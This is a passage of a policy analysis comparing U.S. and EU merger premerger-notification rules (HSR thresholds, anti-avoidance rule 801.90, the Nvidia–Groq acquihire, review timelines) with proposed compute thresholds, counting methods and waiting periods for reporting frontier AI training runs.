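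Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46–63 a year. They do not conclude that stopping all of these deals would benefit society, because the chance to sell a drug to a large company may encourage people to start developing one.

### What the FTC found at five technology companies

Bunching studies infer avoidance from prices, but an agency can order companies to hand over the contracts. In February 2020 the FTC did this with Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, asking for details of acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that they hadn't reported under the HSR Act.

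The resulting 2021 study covered 616 transactions of at least $1 million, excluding hiring events and patent purchases. The price exceeded the HSR threshold in 94 of them, but the company-size test or another exemption may have applied, so the price alone doesn't show that the companies broke the law.

The FTC then checked whether counting other forms of payment would have put more deals over the threshold. Counting deferred or contingent pay for founders and key employees would have added nine deals, and counting debts and other liabilities the buyer took on would have added three. Together, these are at most 12 of the 522 deals that fell below the threshold, or about 2%.

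A stricter way of adding up the price would therefore have caught few of these deals. Most were small, and 65% of all the deals were priced between $1 million and $25 million. Deferred or contingent pay appeared in more than 79% of the deals, so it was a normal way to keep founders from leaving and is weak evidence of avoidance. These findings don't contradict Kepler and his colleagues, who looked for an excess of deals in a narrow price range across the whole economy. The FTC counted acquisitions at every price by five very active buyers, and its totals don't test whether a particular deal would have been priced higher without the threshold.

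Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said the companies had bought start-ups, patents and "entire teams of technologists" largely outside the agency's view. She and Commissioner Rohit Chopra thought the number of unreported deals suggested the agency should change how it interpreted the HSR rules, and possibly the Act itself, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC publishes report summarizing findings from study of unreported Big Tech acquisitions*.

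### Nvidia, Groq and deals that change form

The FTC left hiring out of its count, but technology companies have since used hiring to get much of what a merger would give them. In what lawyers call a reverse acquihire, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders and engineers, while the start-up continues to exist.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection AI and 70 of its employees. It paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Three months later, Amazon hired the founders of Adept AI and about two-thirds of its staff. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* describes both deals.

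In the largest such deal, on 24 December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running finished AI models. It also hired many of Groq's key employees, including its chief executive and president. Nvidia sells about 90% of the high-end graphics processors used in data centres. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, put the price at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Both figures are well over 100 times the HSR threshold.

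Nvidia didn't have to file, regardless of how much it paid. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the FTC's Premerger Notification Office has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR rules. Groq can still use its technology and license it to others, so Nvidia has not acquired it in the legal sense. Hiring people doesn't require a filing either, however important they are.

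In a March 2026 letter, the senators argued that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". Their best argument concerns the engineers. Another company can still license Groq's designs, but the people who would have improved them now work for Nvidia, so the licence will be worth less each year. The senators' claim that Nvidia obtained all of Groq's assets is less convincing, because Groq kept its cloud business and the right to license its technology. They also asked why Nvidia had not bought the company outright, and whether it had chosen this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

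In February, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) had already urged the FTC and DOJ not to let large technology companies use acquihires to avoid normal merger review. Both agencies were paying attention to these deals. In January, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency was watching them more closely, but that no single rule determined when one became a reportable acquisition (Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026)). Officials worried about companies evading the duty to file and about large companies buying up young rivals, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026).

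In March, the FTC's top antitrust official went further, saying that reverse acquihires appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Ferguson mentioned these deals again when he asked for public comments on the HSR rules (Fortes, 2026, in *US FTC seeks input on HSR rule post-vacatur*).

Reuters, citing *The New York Times*, reported in September that DOJ had opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. DOJ could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. By then, Nvidia had already announced a processor that used Groq's technology. A spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured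 its Groq deal* that this defends the outcome but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose this structure.

### Rule 801.90

Under FTC rule 801.90, the agencies ignore any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the Act, and apply the Act to the substance of what the companies did.

HSF Kramer describes enforcement as sporadic and discusses five court cases, all settled. In three from 1988, when the filing threshold was $15 million, an investor who wanted to build a stake in a company quietly bought some of its shares while an investment bank bought more. Under a side agreement, the investor could buy the bank's shares later, and the bank could require the investor to do so. Together the two holdings exceeded the threshold, but on paper neither party had to count the other's shares. The FTC argued that the bank was only the investor's agent.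 One of the investors was Donald Trump, who agreed to pay $750,000.

In 1992 the agencies sued Beazer, a British construction company, over its purchase of Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. Beazer had bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares itself and used a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more.

The next case, in 2019, concerned Toshiba's sale of its medical equipment business to Canon. Toshiba had needed to sell before its financial year ended on 31 March 2016, which left no time for review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options on the business and a single non-voting share, while a new holding company took the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon obtained clearance months later, used the options and took control. The agencies said that Canon had really owned the business since March, because the holding company had almost nothing to gain or lose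 from how the business performed.

In November 2025 the FTC warned Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, that its plan to buy Metsera looked similar, because Novo would have paid $6 billion before filing. Pfizer bought Metsera instead, so no court had to decide on Novo's plan.

All of these arrangements moved money or shares before a filing that the buyer would otherwise have needed. By contrast, HSF Kramer considers it lawful to price a deal just below the threshold, even expressly to avoid filing, because the companies have not bought more than the Act allows. If that is right, rule 801.90 does little about the bunching that Kepler and his colleagues found, unless the parties hide part of the price.

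FTC staff use a "but for" test to identify avoidance. They ask whether the companies would have chosen the same structure if they didn't have to file and wait. Toshiba had an honest business reason to hurry, but that was no defence, because its deal structure saved time only by delaying the filing. A structure that saves tax passes the test if the tax saving is unrelated to filing.

Deals often have both kinds of reason. Nvidia could say that it wanted Groq's engineers quickly, but that probably wouldn't help its case, since a merger would have been slower mainly because of the review. It could also say that it didn't want to run Groq's cloud business or take on its contracts, and those reasons would apply even without a filing duty. To show which reason mattered, DOJ would need internal evidence, such as evidence that Nvidia had planned to buy the whole company and dropped the plan when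 its lawyers explained the waiting period. Companies that expect such an inquiry can be careful about what they write down.

Even if the agencies proved that companies structured a deal to avoid filing, and so disregarded its form, they would still have to show that its substance is an acquisition the Act covers. For Groq, they would have to argue that a non-exclusive licence and a group of employment contracts amount to buying assets or control, which would contradict the FTC's long-standing view of such licences.

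HSF Kramer argues that reverse acquihires generally fall outside the rule because they lack the hidden agents, early payments and later changes of ownership seen in past cases. This shows that there is no close precedent, but not that the rule's broad wording can't apply. The firm also represents companies that may want to use these structures, though it accepts that a licence may be non-exclusive in name only, for example if the start-up dissolves after granting it.

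Changing the definition of a reportable deal may be easier than proving that a company structured a deal to avoid filing. In 2013 the FTC amended its rules to require reports of certain pharmaceutical patent licences that companies had not previously had to report. It could try to do the same for deals that combine a licence with the hiring of most of a company's engineers. In a case like Nvidia's, officials would then need to count the engineers hired but would not have to prove why the company hired them.

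### Would AI developers stay below a compute threshold?

Companies can easily avoid filing a merger when they can choose the number that triggers the requirement. They know the threshold in advance, negotiate the price themselves, and can replace some of it with other benefits. An AI developer also knows the threshold and chooses how much compute to use, but it doesn't have to persuade a seller to accept a lower price.

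A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could get under a 10²⁶ threshold by cutting the run to 9.9 × 10²⁵, which uses about 6% less compute. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the part of the loss that compute can reduce would rise by only about 0.3%, which few users would notice. Cutting a run from 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ would raise that part of the loss by almost 6%, about half of what a developer gains from using ten times as much compute. Developers with runs slightly above the threshold could therefore avoid reporting with little loss of performance, while those planning the largest runs would have to give up much more.

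Whether AI developers would try to avoid filing depends on what filing leads to. The 2024 Commerce proposal involved no wait, and its paperwork would have cost little compared with a $140 million training run, although some developers might still have wanted to keep their plans secret. A mandatory wait would give them a much stronger reason to avoid filing. Leaving 50,000 chips idle for 30 days, at a rental price of $2 an hour each, would cost $72 million. That is a worst case, because the developer could file while still preparing for the run or use the chips for other work.

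The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on whether the law applies to individual runs or to companies. Under California's SB 53, a company about to start its first run above 10²⁶ operations has more to gain from stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ than a company the law already covers.

A bunching study would probably not show regulators whether developers were limiting training runs to avoid filing. Merger researchers can count unreported deals because companies announce many of them, and there are enough to fit a curve. Developers don't publish the compute used in every run, and few companies train frontier models. If an agency expected five runs just below the threshold, a 40% excess would be two more, which could easily happen by chance. A run may also fall below the threshold for technical reasons. For example, better methods could explain why many Claude models are below 10²⁶, even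 if Anthropic had no wish to avoid filing.

Developers could also restructure their training. Instead of doing a large pretraining run, a company could license another developer's model and continue training it, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Whether it would have to report depends on whose compute the law counts. If the law excluded the other developer's compute, the company could obtain a very capable model with a small reportable total, much as Nvidia could spend billions on Groq without making a reportable acquisition.

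An AI version of rule 801.90 would help against obvious tricks, such as stopping a run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and restarting it the next day under another name. It would be much less useful against a developer that simply trains a little less. In the example, the smaller run saves about $8 million in computing costs, which is a real benefit unrelated to filing. The two-level threshold suggested earlier would make this kind of avoidance harder for large developers, because they would have to cut the run by about 90% instead of 6% to get below the 10²⁵ line for big spenders.

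## How should the compute of a training run be counted?

A filing threshold does little if a company can split one large deal into several small ones. The HSR rules address this by requiring buyers to add linked purchases together.

Suppose Larch, the pump maker, buys one factory from Tern for $80 million in March and agrees in June to buy another for $70 million. Each price is below the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million. But a buyer must add the value of any assets it acquired from the same seller in the previous 180 days, so the June deal counts as $150 million. If both companies are large enough, Larch has to file before closing the June deal. If Larch waits until December to agree to the second purchase, it can count the two separately.

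Shares have no such time limit. If Larch already owns Tern shares worth $60 million and wants to buy another $80 million, it counts the whole $140 million, even if it bought the first shares ten years ago.

It also makes no difference which subsidiary signs the contract, because the rules count an ultimate parent company and everything it controls as one person, for both buyer and seller. Control of a corporation means holding at least half of its voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. The agencies can apply all these rules without asking why Larch bought the factories separately.

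### A run, a model, a family or a developer

Adding up purchases works for mergers because a company that buys two $70 million factories owns $140 million of factories. With compute, it matters whether the training runs contribute to the same model. A developer that trains two unrelated models with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP each has used 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither model benefits from the compute used to train the other. If it trains one model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later continues training it with another 7 × 10²⁵, the final model benefits from all of it.

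A single run is too narrow a unit for counting compute. Developers pause runs to fix faults, restart them from saved copies and move from one stage to the next, so where one run ends depends partly on how the developer keeps its records.

A model family, meaning all the versions made from one pretrained base, is too broad a unit for counting compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a base with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes three versions, for programming, science and conversation, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning for each. The family took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each version benefited from only 9 × 10²⁵. The family total is right only if the developer merges the three versions' weights into one model. In that case, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute behind all the merged weights.

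A developer's total compute over a month or a year is a still broader measure. State Senator Josh Becker's California bill of December 2026 would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports of how they divide their computing resources among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers (Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). Such totals would help a state limit the overall pace of development, which is the bill's aim. They are less useful for identifying a frontier training run, because a hundred experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP add up to 10²⁶ without producing a frontier model.

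The best unit for a pre-training report is therefore the model, and the count should include all the compute that went into its final weights. Existing definitions mostly take this approach, but they disagree about which compute to include.

### What the definitions include

Under the July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act, the count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The text doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data. Rep. Lori Trahan's office shortens the list to the original run and later substantial modifications.

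The bill separately defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. That definition makes sense for deciding when a developer must publish a new report, but it fits poorly in a clause about training, since releasing weights takes almost no compute. "Any further training" would be clearer. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for the term, and those criteria could fix this.

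California's SB 53, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, has a similar list but uses the phrase "material modifications". It also covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. The July federal text leaves out those words. If a developer starts a run on 1 May that will reach 10²⁶ on 20 June, California's definition clearly covers the developer in May, but under the federal text the developer could argue that it had not yet trained a frontier model. A law that requires notice before training needs to refer to planned compute, because the run has not used any compute yet.

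Under the broader EU guidelines, providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples that a model produces), unless the data are publicly accessible. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf also counts, much as a subsidiary's purchases do in merger law. The July FRONTIER text adds up affiliates' revenue and spending, but it lacks similar wording for their compute and should include it.

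The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pretraining compute. Scaling laws described how performance improved with pretraining compute, so regulators had little evidence about how performance would relate to a total that included fine-tuning. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting after each change would be a burden. Fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure Heim and Koessler knew of was 14%, excluding a small robotics model.

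The last argument has become much weaker. Pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The objection about scaling laws is harder to dismiss. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A FLOP used late in development may therefore add much more capability than one used early, yet a simple sum counts them equally. This is a reason to test the finished model as well as count compute, but leaving out the later FLOP would make the count even less accurate.

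### One model, three totals

A worked example, with invented figures and a threshold of 10²⁶, shows how much the definition matters.

A developer plans to pretrain a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

It will then use 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Some of the training text will come from an older model with 1 trillion parameters, which will write 20 trillion tokens. Generating text needs only the prediction step, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this takes

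2 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, as Heim and Koessler recommended | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning, as the July FRONTIER text lists them | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| These and private synthetic data, as in the EU guidelines | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

(In the EU itself, where the threshold is 10²⁵, all three totals would require a notice.)

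The older model wrote ten answers to each question, and the developer will train on only the best one. If the developer counted only the answers it kept, data generation would come to 4 × 10²⁴ and the total to 9.4 × 10²⁵, below the threshold again. The Commission's guidelines rule this out. In their example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten.

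The Commission is right to count the compute used to generate answers that are later discarded. A developer can get much the same effect as reinforcement learning by generating many answers, discarding the poor ones and fine-tuning on the rest. Failed attempts clearly belong in the compute total for reinforcement learning, so leaving out the discarded answers would treat two very similar methods differently.

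The main practical objection is that a developer may buy synthetic data from another company and not know how large a model produced it. In that case, the rule could set a default number of FLOP per token. The guidelines exclude public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. But a developer knows which data it generated itself, so a pre-training rule could limit the exclusion to data that others made.

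### What developers may leave out

Some exclusions are easy to defend. During training, chips may discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an association of leading AI companies, recommends not counting this recomputation because it doesn't make the model more capable. The EU guidelines also exclude it.

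This exclusion complicates outside checks. A developer that recomputes everything uses about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so the chips would perform 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example's pretraining while the developer reported 6 × 10²⁵. An official comparing the report with records of chip use would find a third more computation than reported. If the developer reports recomputation separately, the official can reconcile the two numbers.

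The Commission also excludes evaluations and red-teaming. If they counted, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to test its model less.

Abandoned work is harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions and branches of a model because their information is not explicitly part of the final one. The EU guidelines exclude exploratory research and failed experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. These exclusions are often sensible. If a run fails after a week and the developer starts again from the beginning, the compute used that week does not contribute to the final weights.

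But suppose the developer runs five versions of the reinforcement learning stage, each using 3 × 10²⁵, and keeps the best. Under the Forum's approach, it counts 3 × 10²⁵. If it followed the Commission's reasoning about samples, it would count 1.5 × 10²⁶, because it needed all five to find the best one. Neither answer is clearly wrong. But if experiments are excluded and the developer decides which work to call an experiment, it has a reason to choose labels that lower its count.

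A rule can reduce this incentive without counting everything. It could leave abandoned branches out of the total but require the developer to list each one above, say, 10²⁵ FLOP and explain why it was excluded. Officials would see the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used on the four losing versions and could question the exclusion. The list would be short, because few experiments are that large.

The same approach would suit distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Including it would make a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP count as a frontier model whenever its teacher was one, and developers would have to report thousands of small models. But the student may be more capable than its own training compute suggests, so the developer should name the teacher in the notice.

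The Forum also proposes that a developer with several versions of one foundation model above the threshold report only the best in each six-month period. This would save work when reporting finished models, but it can't be applied before training, when nobody knows which version will be best. A single pre-training notice could instead cover the shared base and list the planned versions.

### When another company modifies the model

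Companies often start from a model that someone else trained, so a rule has to specify whether the compute used to train that model counts toward their total. The July FRONTIER text can naturally be read as counting the original run regardless of who carried it out. A university that used 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune a public model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might then count as having trained a frontier model, even though it added less than 0.001% to the total.

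The EU guidelines avoid this with a one-third test. A company that modifies another provider's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The university would need more than 4 × 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies that modify models will become providers only in exceptional circumstances. If the original poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

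The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while a model a tenth of its size would need a tenth as much. With a fraction, the test depends mainly on how much new data the company uses relative to the original training data. For Llama, a third of the original compute would be enough to train it on about 5.2 trillion more tokens.

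If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original total, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

The test applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text makes this explicit. Further training by the original provider, however extensive, never creates a new model in this sense.

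The one-third test was designed to decide who is responsible for a modified model, and it is less suitable for deciding who should report a frontier training run. Suppose a company starts from a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to add 2 × 10²⁵. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the addition is 22% of the original compute, so it doesn't meet the one-third test. The original run may also have gone unreported, because it was below the 10²⁶ threshold.

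A pre-training rule could combine the two approaches. A company would have to report if the model's total compute, including inherited compute, will exceed 10²⁶ and the company itself will add at least 10²⁵. This would cover the second company but not the university. The rule should also add together the compute from successive modifications by the same company, as the HSR rules do with purchases of shares.

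### Estimates and amended notices

Before training starts, all of these totals are forecasts, and the one for reinforcement learning is usually the least certain. The developer may have to estimate it from the hardware, for which the European Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed and U the share of that speed it achieves. With 20,000 chips, a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, 58 days of reinforcement learning comes to about 3 × 10²⁵. If utilisation turns out to be 40% over the same period, the total is 4 × 10²⁵.

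The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and asks the provider to document its assumptions. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider reached it. The Forum's 5% tolerance covers arithmetic shortcuts, such as ignoring small parts of the network, but not uncertainty about the plan.

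A 30% margin matters most near the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁵ could end up between 6.3 × 10²⁵ and about 1.2 × 10²⁶. To catch runs that may cross the threshold, a law could require a report whenever the estimate plus its margin reaches 10²⁶. With a 30% margin, that covers any estimate of about 7.7 × 10²⁵ or more. Some developers would file for runs that end up below the threshold, but an unnecessary notice is a small burden for a developer spending $100 million on a run. A developer with a more precise estimate could use a narrower margin, which would give developers a reason to forecast carefully.

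Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method was not critical, because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the gap between 9 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations is about three months of growth. Their point is fair for long-term trends, but a developer still needs to know whether it has to file before a particular run.

Some runs will outgrow their notices. The EU guidelines tell a provider whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and to notify the Commission if the total will cross the line. They have no equivalent step for a model that is already above it. A provider that gave notice of 2 × 10²⁵ could go on to use 2 × 10²⁶ without crossing another compute threshold. (If the Commission has accepted an argument that the model poses no systemic risk, the provider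 must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.)

Merger law has a better model for this. Besides the minimum for filing, the HSR rules set higher thresholds for purchases of shares, including $267.8 million and $1.339 billion in 2026. A buyer that files for the lowest threshold can keep buying for five years, but must file again before reaching the next one. A filing also lapses if the buyer doesn't reach the threshold it filed for within a year after the waiting period ends.

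An AI rule could set thresholds at 10²⁶, 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. The developer in the example reported 1.3 × 10²⁶, so it could extend its reinforcement learning to 9 × 10²⁵ and reach a total of 1.9 × 10²⁶ without a new notice. To continue to 3.5 × 10²⁶, it would have to amend the notice before crossing the second threshold. The notice would also lapse if training hadn't begun within a year, because the methods and forecast would probably be out of date by then.

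A change in compute shouldn't be the only reason to amend a notice. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could share a run's expected dates, compute and capability level, and a description of the pretraining data. If the developer in the example decided to add a large collection of biological sequences, total compute might barely change, but officials would have good reason to want to know. An amendment could be a page long, with the old and new figures for each stage.

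### Would a purpose clause help?

Legal scholars have identified gaps in existing definitions of training compute. One response is a clause like the FTC's rule 801.90, under which the agency disregards arrangements made to avoid filing.

As with mergers, the agency would have to prove why a developer chose an arrangement, and the run might be over before the agency had the evidence. A broad purpose clause would also leave honest developers less sure whether they had to file.

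Objective counting rules don't depend on a developer's motive. If all training that contributes to the same weights counts together, it doesn't matter why a developer stopped for a week between stages. HSR's 180-day rule also ignores motive. It sometimes links independent purchases and misses related ones that are further apart, but a buyer needs only the purchase dates to apply it.

Rules for counting compute may not need a time limit, because a developer normally knows which saved copy of a model it started from. Merger regulators have to infer from timing that two factory purchases belong together. The rules could require the notice to include the model's history, back to the first pretraining run.

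A purpose clause is still worth having for arrangements that the drafters didn't foresee, provided the agency can also update the counting rules. The Commission plans to revise its guidelines as technology changes, and it states that its list of excluded compute may change. Once officials have seen a new arrangement, they can add it to the count for every developer, which is fairer and easier than proving each developer's motive.

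## How long should a developer wait, and what can the agency do at the end?

The HSR Act gives the agencies 30 days to review a merger, but a serious investigation takes most of a year. Much of the extra time comes from second requests and from extensions that companies accept to avoid a lawsuit. A waiting period for training runs could grow in the same way, and each extra month would cost the developer far more if its chips sat idle.

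### The American clock

The first waiting period usually lasts 30 days, and sometimes 15, but it can end sooner. Companies may ask for early termination when they file, and if neither agency wants to investigate, the FTC's Premerger Notification Office can let them close the deal immediately.

The agencies stopped granting early termination in February 2021 and resumed in March 2025. During those four years, companies with plainly harmless deals generally had to wait the full 30 days. *DAMITT Q1 2026*, a report by Dechert, a law firm that tracks merger reviews, finds that the agencies now grant early termination far less often than before the suspension.

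A second request extends the wait until 30 days after both companies comply, or 10 days for a cash tender offer. The Act allows only one such request to each company, which, as Collins notes, encourages staff to ask for everything at once. A request often covers the files of 60 to 120 employees, though the agencies are trying to reduce that to about 30.

Congress expected a much lighter process. Representative Rodino said in 1976 that "lengthy delays and extended searches should consequently be rare", because the agencies would mostly ask for data the companies had already assembled. Congress had also dropped an "automatic stay" from the bill, for fear that many months of delay would kill most mergers.

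The Act doesn't clearly settle who decides when a company has complied with a second request. In 2005 the video rental chain Blockbuster tried to buy its rival Hollywood Video. Blockbuster's outside lawyers spent almost 16,000 hours responding to the second request and delivered the equivalent of more than 1,900 boxes of documents. FTC staff said the response was deficient, so in the agency's view the final 30-day waiting period had never begun. Blockbuster replied that the period had begun and would continue unless a court ordered otherwise.

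The FTC sued on 4 March. Five days later it agreed to stop contesting compliance, and the companies agreed to wait until 21 March. No court ruled on the question. Collins represented Blockbuster but sets out both readings of the Act.

### How 30 days becomes ten months

The agency and the companies cannot extend the statutory period by agreement, so they use two workarounds.

One way to get more time is to withdraw the filing and submit it again, which lawyers call "pull and refile". In the pump merger described earlier, the first period ends on 15 July. Suppose by 13 July FTC staff have found no problem but still have several water utilities to call. Without more time, they would have to issue a second request. Larch withdraws its filing that day and refiles on 15 July, and a new 30-day period runs to 14 August. Larch pays no second fee if it refiles within two business days and the deal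 hasn't materially changed, but this exemption works only once. According to Collins, staff suggest refiling only when they believe they can finish in the extra time.

The other workaround is a timing agreement, a contract in which the companies promise not to close for a set time after the statutory period ends. Suppose the FTC did issue a second request, and Larch and Tern complied on 1 December. The statutory wait ends on 31 December. The FTC asks for a typical extension of 60 days, 30 for its staff and 30 for senior officials. The companies may then close on 1 March, nine months after they signed.

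The Act doesn't require Larch and Tern to accept a timing agreement. But if they refuse, the staff will spend December preparing a lawsuit instead of listening to their arguments, and the agency will sue if it can't finish its review in time. Companies that hope to settle also need the extra weeks. Collins knows of no case where companies broke such an agreement.

Dechert measures how long significant merger investigations take, starting from the day the companies announce the deal. It counts an investigation as significant if it ends in a settlement, a lawsuit, a public closing statement or an abandonment that the agency announces. The average rose from 7.1 months in 2011 to 12.3 months in 2025. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) gives 9.9 months for the first half of 2026. The two 30-day statutory periods make up only about a fifth of those 9.9 months.

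The recent improvement is smaller than the averages suggest. The median fell from 11.6 months to 10.8, so a few quick cases explain much of the drop in the average, and only nine investigations ended in that half-year. In 2017 the median was 9.1 months, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*. Dechert also reports an average of 9.8 months for deals announced in 2025, but that excludes 2025 deals still under review in July 2026, which will be among the slowest.

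Akin's *Agency Time Report Volume 6* (2026), from another law firm, attributes most of the improvement to DOJ, whose investigations in the first half of 2026 were about two months shorter than the FTC's. DOJ has since offered companies a way to avoid the enormous second request. Companies first hand over documents on the issues most likely to decide the case, and about five weeks later DOJ closes the investigation, narrows it or continues in full. It is too early to know whether this works.

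Dechert's figures exclude investigations that an agency drops without saying anything. Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement* reports that investigations closed without agency action in the third quarter of 2025 had lasted 14.6 months on average, longer than those that led to enforcement. One quarter is a small sample, and some of these deals may have been hard to judge, but an AI agency with a similar record would mostly delay harmless training runs.

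### The European clock

Under the EU Merger Regulation, the European Commission has 25 working days in the first phase to clear a deal or open an in-depth investigation, or 35 if the companies offer commitments, such as selling a factory. The in-depth second phase lasts 90 working days. Late commitments add 15, and the companies can agree to up to 20 more. Under these deadlines, the longest possible review is 160 working days, or about seven and a half months.

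The Commission can also stop the clock. If the companies don't provide information it needs, it can demand the information by formal decision and suspend the deadline until they provide it. A review with 40 working days left when the clock stops still has 40 left when it starts again, even if two months have passed.

Most of the flexibility comes before the review deadline starts to run. Companies normally send the Commission a draft filing and answer several rounds of questions before they file formally. They could skip these talks, but the Commission might then declare the filing incomplete, and the deadline wouldn't run. Commission staff have a good reason to ask as much as possible before the deadline applies.

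In the second quarter of 2026, the Commission cleared two deals with commitments in the standard 35 working days (seven weeks), without an extension. But Dechert counts about 7.8 months from announcement to decision, and the companies filed roughly five months after signing.

In-depth cases take longer, averaging 15.5 months in 2025. Even if every one had used all 160 working days, about half of that time would have fallen outside the official clock. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2021* (2021) reports that the seven in-depth cases then pending had taken more than ten months on average to reach formal filing. Companies need some of those months to prepare papers and negotiate, so the Commission isn't responsible for all of the delay.

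European companies also withdraw and refile. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2023* (2023) noted that the practice had returned in significant first-phase cases and questioned whether the first phase was long enough for deals that need remedies.

Both systems set short legal deadlines, but reviews take a long time in practice. American agencies get most of their extra time after the first deadline, while the Commission gets much of it before filing. A legislature that writes "30 days" into an AI law should therefore also say how the agency may extend the period, how often and up to what total. Otherwise the agency and the developers will settle these points in private.

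### Who can stop a merger

Companies agree to extra months because of what the agency can do at the end.

To block a merger, the FTC and DOJ have to persuade a federal judge. Because section 7 of the Clayton Act covers mergers that "may" lessen competition, they need to show only a reasonable probability of harm to competition. When the FTC asks for a preliminary injunction, the judge considers how likely the FTC is to ultimately win the case and weighs the interests on each side, including the public's.

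Most merger disputes end without going to court. Of the 243 significant investigations from 2016 to mid-2026 in the figures Collins reproduces, 60% ended in a settlement and 12% in an abandoned deal. The agencies went to court in 24% and closed the remaining 4% with a public statement. The proportions vary with the administration. In 2024, companies abandoned nine of 17 deals and settled three, while in the first half of 2026 they settled seven of nine.

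The European Commission can prohibit a deal that would significantly impede effective competition without going to court, and the companies can't close while they appeal. Slow courts therefore hurt the companies. Illumina won its case over the Grail purchase two years after the Commission had prohibited the deal. In the United States, delay can instead hurt the agency, because the companies may merge if it isn't ready to sue when the waiting period ends.

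States can still challenge a merger after federal regulators clear it. DOJ closed its investigation of Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after eight months, and a group of state attorneys general then sued to block the deal.

### What an AI agency could do

Biden's executive order and the 2024 proposed rule gave Commerce no power over a training run, so a mandatory wait would have added little. Officials could have prepared tests or warned other agencies while the developer trained the model.

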